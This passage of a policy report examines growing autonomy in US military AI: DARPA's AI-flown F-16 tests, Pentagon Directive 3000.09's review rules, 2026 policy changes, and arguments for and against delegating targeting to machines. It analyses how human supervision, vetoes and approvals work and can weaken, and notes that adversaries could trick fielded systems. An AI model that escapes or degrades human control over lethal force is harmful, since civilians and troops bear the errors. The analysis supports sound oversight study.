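From December 2022, ACE's software flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. In September 2023, the software flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off. DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights, but did not announce who won. Even if all 21 test flights had passed without a takeover, the true takeover rate could still have been as high as about one flight in seven. Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of software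 over the 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same program.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the standard fleet in tests for its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme. A kit connects the agent to the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. The pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control, so the human is on the loop.

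| Stage | What the software did | What the human did | How the software learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Flew a simulated F-16 | Fought against it | Trial and error in simulation |
| ACE's X-62A flights, 2022–2023 | Flew a real jet, including in mock dogfights | Sat on board, ready to switch it off | Mainly in simulation, with changes by engineers between flights |
| AIR's F-16 flights, 2026 | Flew a standard F-16 | Monitored it from the cockpit, able to take control | Not stated, though one official's remark points to simulation |

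None of these tests shows software learning to need its pilot less. The pilot decides when to take over, so there are no requests for help to count. In its announcement about the F-16, DARPA doesn't mention retraining the agent on pilots' takeovers, as HG-DAgger would. It also doesn't report how many takeovers there were, so outsiders can't tell whether pilots are taking control less often.

According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and DARPA wants to move on to combat beyond it. That is harder because software has to act on incomplete sensor data and may not be able to tell whether a distant aircraft is hostile. James Valpiani, then AIR's programme manager, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far to trust it. DARPA eventually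 wants pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, but a pilot directing several could not watch each one as closely as the test pilots now watch theirs.

### Operators, radio links and speed

The military has reasons to reduce human involvement that don't depend on how much a machine has learned, including a shortage of people. In a commentary quoted by Defense One, Petraeus and Flanagan argue that the supply of trained staff and the organization behind them limited American drone operations in the Middle East more than the number of aircraft did. At nearly 150 people per continuous Predator patrol, 100 patrols would need almost 15,000 people. Software that flies the aircraft would replace only some of them, because many maintain the aircraft or analyse the video.

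Another reason is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that loses its link can return home, circle until the link comes back, or continue the mission without its operator. Only the last completes the mission on time, so jamming can defeat any drone that needs an operator's permission to act. DARPA is also looking for robots that can reason without a connection to a distant data centre, which would save the time and battery power they use to send video and wait for commands.

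Speed creates a similar problem. Suppose eight missiles will reach a ship in 20 seconds and an operator needs five seconds to approve each interception. The operator can approve only four. If the system fires unless the operator objects, it can engage all eight, but the operator can still consider only four.

Speed matters in attack as well as defence. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that the United States carried out precision strikes in Iran at a faster rate than ever before in its modern history, apparently with the help of AI in its targeting systems. The need for speed is less clear in attack, because an attacker can often choose to strike fewer targets and examine each one for longer, while a ship's crew cannot postpone an incoming missile.

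### The 2027 budget and the planned command

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would increase funding for its lead drone warfare office about 240-fold, from $226 million to $54 billion, according to Defense One. Petraeus and Flanagan warn that much of the money will be wasted unless the military first works out how operators will buy, train on, use and maintain the new weapons. The request is a poor measure of how many decisions machines will make, because drones that people steer remotely also cost money.

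On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Southern Command, the regional headquarters for Latin America, had already announced a smaller autonomous warfare command.

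As of early December, the national command is still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that gives the Pentagon until January 7, 2027, to send the president its choice of commander. The command is supposed to reach an initial level of operation by October 1, 2027. Creating it requires a law, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass one.

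The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly. The mission statement that Vincent quotes doesn't cover which decisions those systems should make. The command will also need people, and one of the memo's deadlines concerns new career fields for robotics specialists.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on how much a weapon may decide is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, who headed a Pentagon policy office during the revision, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials and others often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement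 that doesn't exist.

A person can exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. A ship's captain might switch on the missile defences for an hour, knowing what they will fire at and where. That judgment covers every interception in that hour, even though the captain doesn't approve each one.

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator still does. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

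| Type of weapon | The operator's role | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or a specific group of them | No |
| Supervised autonomous, for defence against sudden or massed attacks | Watches and can stop an engagement | No, if it targets only objects and protects crewed bases or vehicles |
| Supervised autonomous, for defending deployed uncrewed vehicles | Watches and can stop an engagement | No, if it targets only objects |
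| Other autonomous weapons that apply lethal force | Activates the weapon, and may or may not supervise it | Yes |

An operator who sends a missile against a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a specific group, even if the missile chooses which tank to hit. An operator who tells the missile to attack any tank of a certain model has selected only a type of target, so the missile would count as autonomous. The directive does not cover an AI agent that only flies an unarmed aircraft.

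Three top officials must approve each weapon that needs the senior review, once before formal development and again before the military fields it. Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, and accounts for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target. Before fielding, they look for test results under realistic conditions, trained operators, a completed legal review and a way of monitoring changes that could cause failures.

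An approved weapon needs a new review if the software, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change enough. This is sensible for systems that engineers keep updating, although the reviewers have to judge how much change is enough. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The Department of Defense requires a weapon to stop or get more input from its operator if it can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, the weapon can't get that input, so it must then stop. But the rule doesn't require more input when a weapon is operating in the intended area and time and misidentifies a bus as a tank with high confidence.

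The directive gives no maximum error rate. It requires testing that provides "sufficient confidence" and defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. The definition includes the mission because a weapon that never fires would have the lowest risk. However, this wording leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgment, and outsiders know little about how they exercise it.

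In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still disclosing little about which weapons the process covers. There may have been no reviews before 2019 because nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or because the exemptions covered everything the military wanted.

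### Revised rules in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for removing unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and keeps commanders accountable for how they use them. There is no clear public confirmation that the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest version that outsiders can examine.

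Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo on AI apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. The memo's practical effect is uncertain because it did not rewrite the directive, which Trump ordered the Pentagon to update five months later.

The department also began demanding that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon responded with unprecedented coercive measures against the company. Trump's memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI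 system that the military depends on, which would leave suppliers little say over how much the military delegates to machines.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, so the Pentagon could not drop it by revising its own policy. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes the requirement to a provision by Senator Mark Kelly, but according to the Arms Control Association, most of the text comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons that the committee combined with parts of Kelly's.

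The draft is also more specific than the directive. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, stop them and return them to manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses can give an early warning, as Waymo's errors in construction zones did.

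The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. It would not ban lethal autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of them and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and the committee's draft was not law.

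Both the directive and the Senate's text focus on weapons, but AI can influence a strike long before anyone fires a weapon, for example by recommending targets to a commander. The House Armed Services Committee therefore wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would close an important gap, because a person who approves a strike based on an AI's list may have little independent information about the targets on it.

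The military's targeting doctrine may already have changed this part of the process. On June 25, 2026, Bloomberg reported on a revised doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April without announcing it. According to SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's summary of that report, commanders no longer approve each engagement in advance. Instead, they supervise the AI's target recommendations, watch for civilians and can veto a strike, sometimes with only seconds to do so. The doctrine is not public, and a second-hand summary is weak evidence of its exact wording or of how units apply it.

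If the summary is accurate, the change is large, because it reverses what happens when a person runs out of time. Suppose AI proposes 1,000 targets in a day and a commander needs two minutes to check each one properly, which would take more than 33 hours in total. If each strike needs approval, the military has to wait before attacking the unchecked targets, but if strikes go ahead unless someone vetoes them, it attacks those targets without a proper check.

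### Independence through testing and through policy

A machine can become independent because tests show that it performs well enough without help, or because policy changes, without any new evidence about its performance. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons are technically capable of full autonomy and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If the military changed the policy, those weapons would start choosing targets with the same software, sensors and error rate they have now.

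Suppose a drone misidentifies 3% of the vehicles it examines, and operators who must approve each strike catch two-thirds of these errors. The drone then wrongly attacks 1% of the vehicles. Under a new policy, the operators only watch and veto, so they have less time and catch one-third of the errors. The share of vehicles wrongly attacked doubles to 2%, although the drone is no less accurate. To keep that share at 1%, the drone's error rate would have to fall to 1.5% before the policy changed. Confirming that it had would take about 200 realistic tests without an error.

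Under the 2023 directive, the military would normally need a senior review before using a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously. The review is supposed to ensure that someone presents evidence like this, but a waiver or a rewritten directive could remove that step. By contrast, the exemption for missile defence rests mainly on necessity, since nobody could approve each interception in time. The targets are also objects, and an operator can still stop the system.

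DARPA's flights are a public example of software earning a larger role step by step. The software won in simulation, then flew a specially modified jet, and now flies a standard one, with a pilot on board both jets. But these tests mostly concern flying, including getting into position to shoot. Winning every dogfight would not show that an agent can tell whether it should shoot.

### Arguments over wider delegation

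Supporters of wider delegation point to competition as well as the shortages of operators, radio links and time. In his memorandum, Trump argues that rival countries are building and using autonomous military technology with little regard for human oversight. Some American defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Competition is an argument for being able to build such weapons, but it doesn't show that they would make good decisions. A military that fields unreliable weapons early may gain nothing from being first.

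Another argument is that machines could make war less destructive. Trump's memorandum states that AI can enable precise operations that harm fewer civilians. If a tired crew misidentifies 3% of targets and software misidentifies 1% of the same targets, more people will die by mistake if the crew decides. The argument is sound where someone has measured both rates under the same conditions, but the memorandum provides no such figures. A person and a machine may also make different mistakes, so an independent human check could still prevent some of the machine's.

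Automation in weapons is not new. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who helped plan the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Pentagon's strategy documents describe AI in a supporting role, as a way to help personnel rather than replace them, and leave decisions with military leaders.

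Critics reply that a machine meant to support human decisions can come to control them without anyone formally handing it control. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on international law, argues that faster targeting leaves less time for deliberation, that large numbers of targets make careful review harder, and that AI's apparent authority encourages people to defer to it. RUSI similarly warns that when people and machines work at different speeds, the technology may drive human decisions. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms had far more time than a commander who must veto a strike within seconds. Requiring a human to approve every strike therefore offers limited protection if that person can't examine the targets.

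Gallego (2026), a letter to the Pentagon from Senator Ruben Gallego, warns that autonomous weapons might attack American troops by mistake. The United States could also lose its bases in an allied country, or its right to fly over it, after an accident there, which gives enemies a reason to trick hastily fielded systems into causing one. Testing against ordinary errors would not be enough, because an enemy would look for situations that the tests had missed. If thousands of drones run the same software, a trick that works on one might work on all of them. Gallego doubts that a 90-day deadline leaves enough time to analyse these risks.

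Delegating decisions to machines also raises the question of who is responsible for a wrongful attack. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if an autonomous system killed civilians without a clear human decision-maker. The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian casualties whatever technology they use, as a CNN story published by KTVZ explains. A court can therefore hold a commander responsible, but one who had seconds to object may have had little real control over the result.

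The arguments for delegation are most convincing for defence against missiles and drones, where delay can be fatal and the targets are objects. They are much weaker for attacks on people, or on vehicles in places where civilians live, because the military can usually wait for a person to look and a wrong decision can't be undone. People debating policy often call both kinds of use "autonomous", which makes it easy to use the need for fast missile defence to justify looser rules on attack.

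### Staff and money for oversight

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon was short of people to apply the rules on testing and human judgment. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, the division in charge of responsible AI use had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

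A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken up their time. The GAO recommended that the department address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter. The GAO's staffing figures are several months old, so the division may have hired since.

The division does not approve weapons, but the 2023 directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with the responsible AI plan, and the division's parent office is supposed to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons. Unfinished parts of the plan could leave the senior reviewers with fewer concrete standards to apply.

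The Pentagon has also proposed cutting the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate's draft would require that office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The cut would come as the Pentagon hopes to spend $54 billion on drone warfare.
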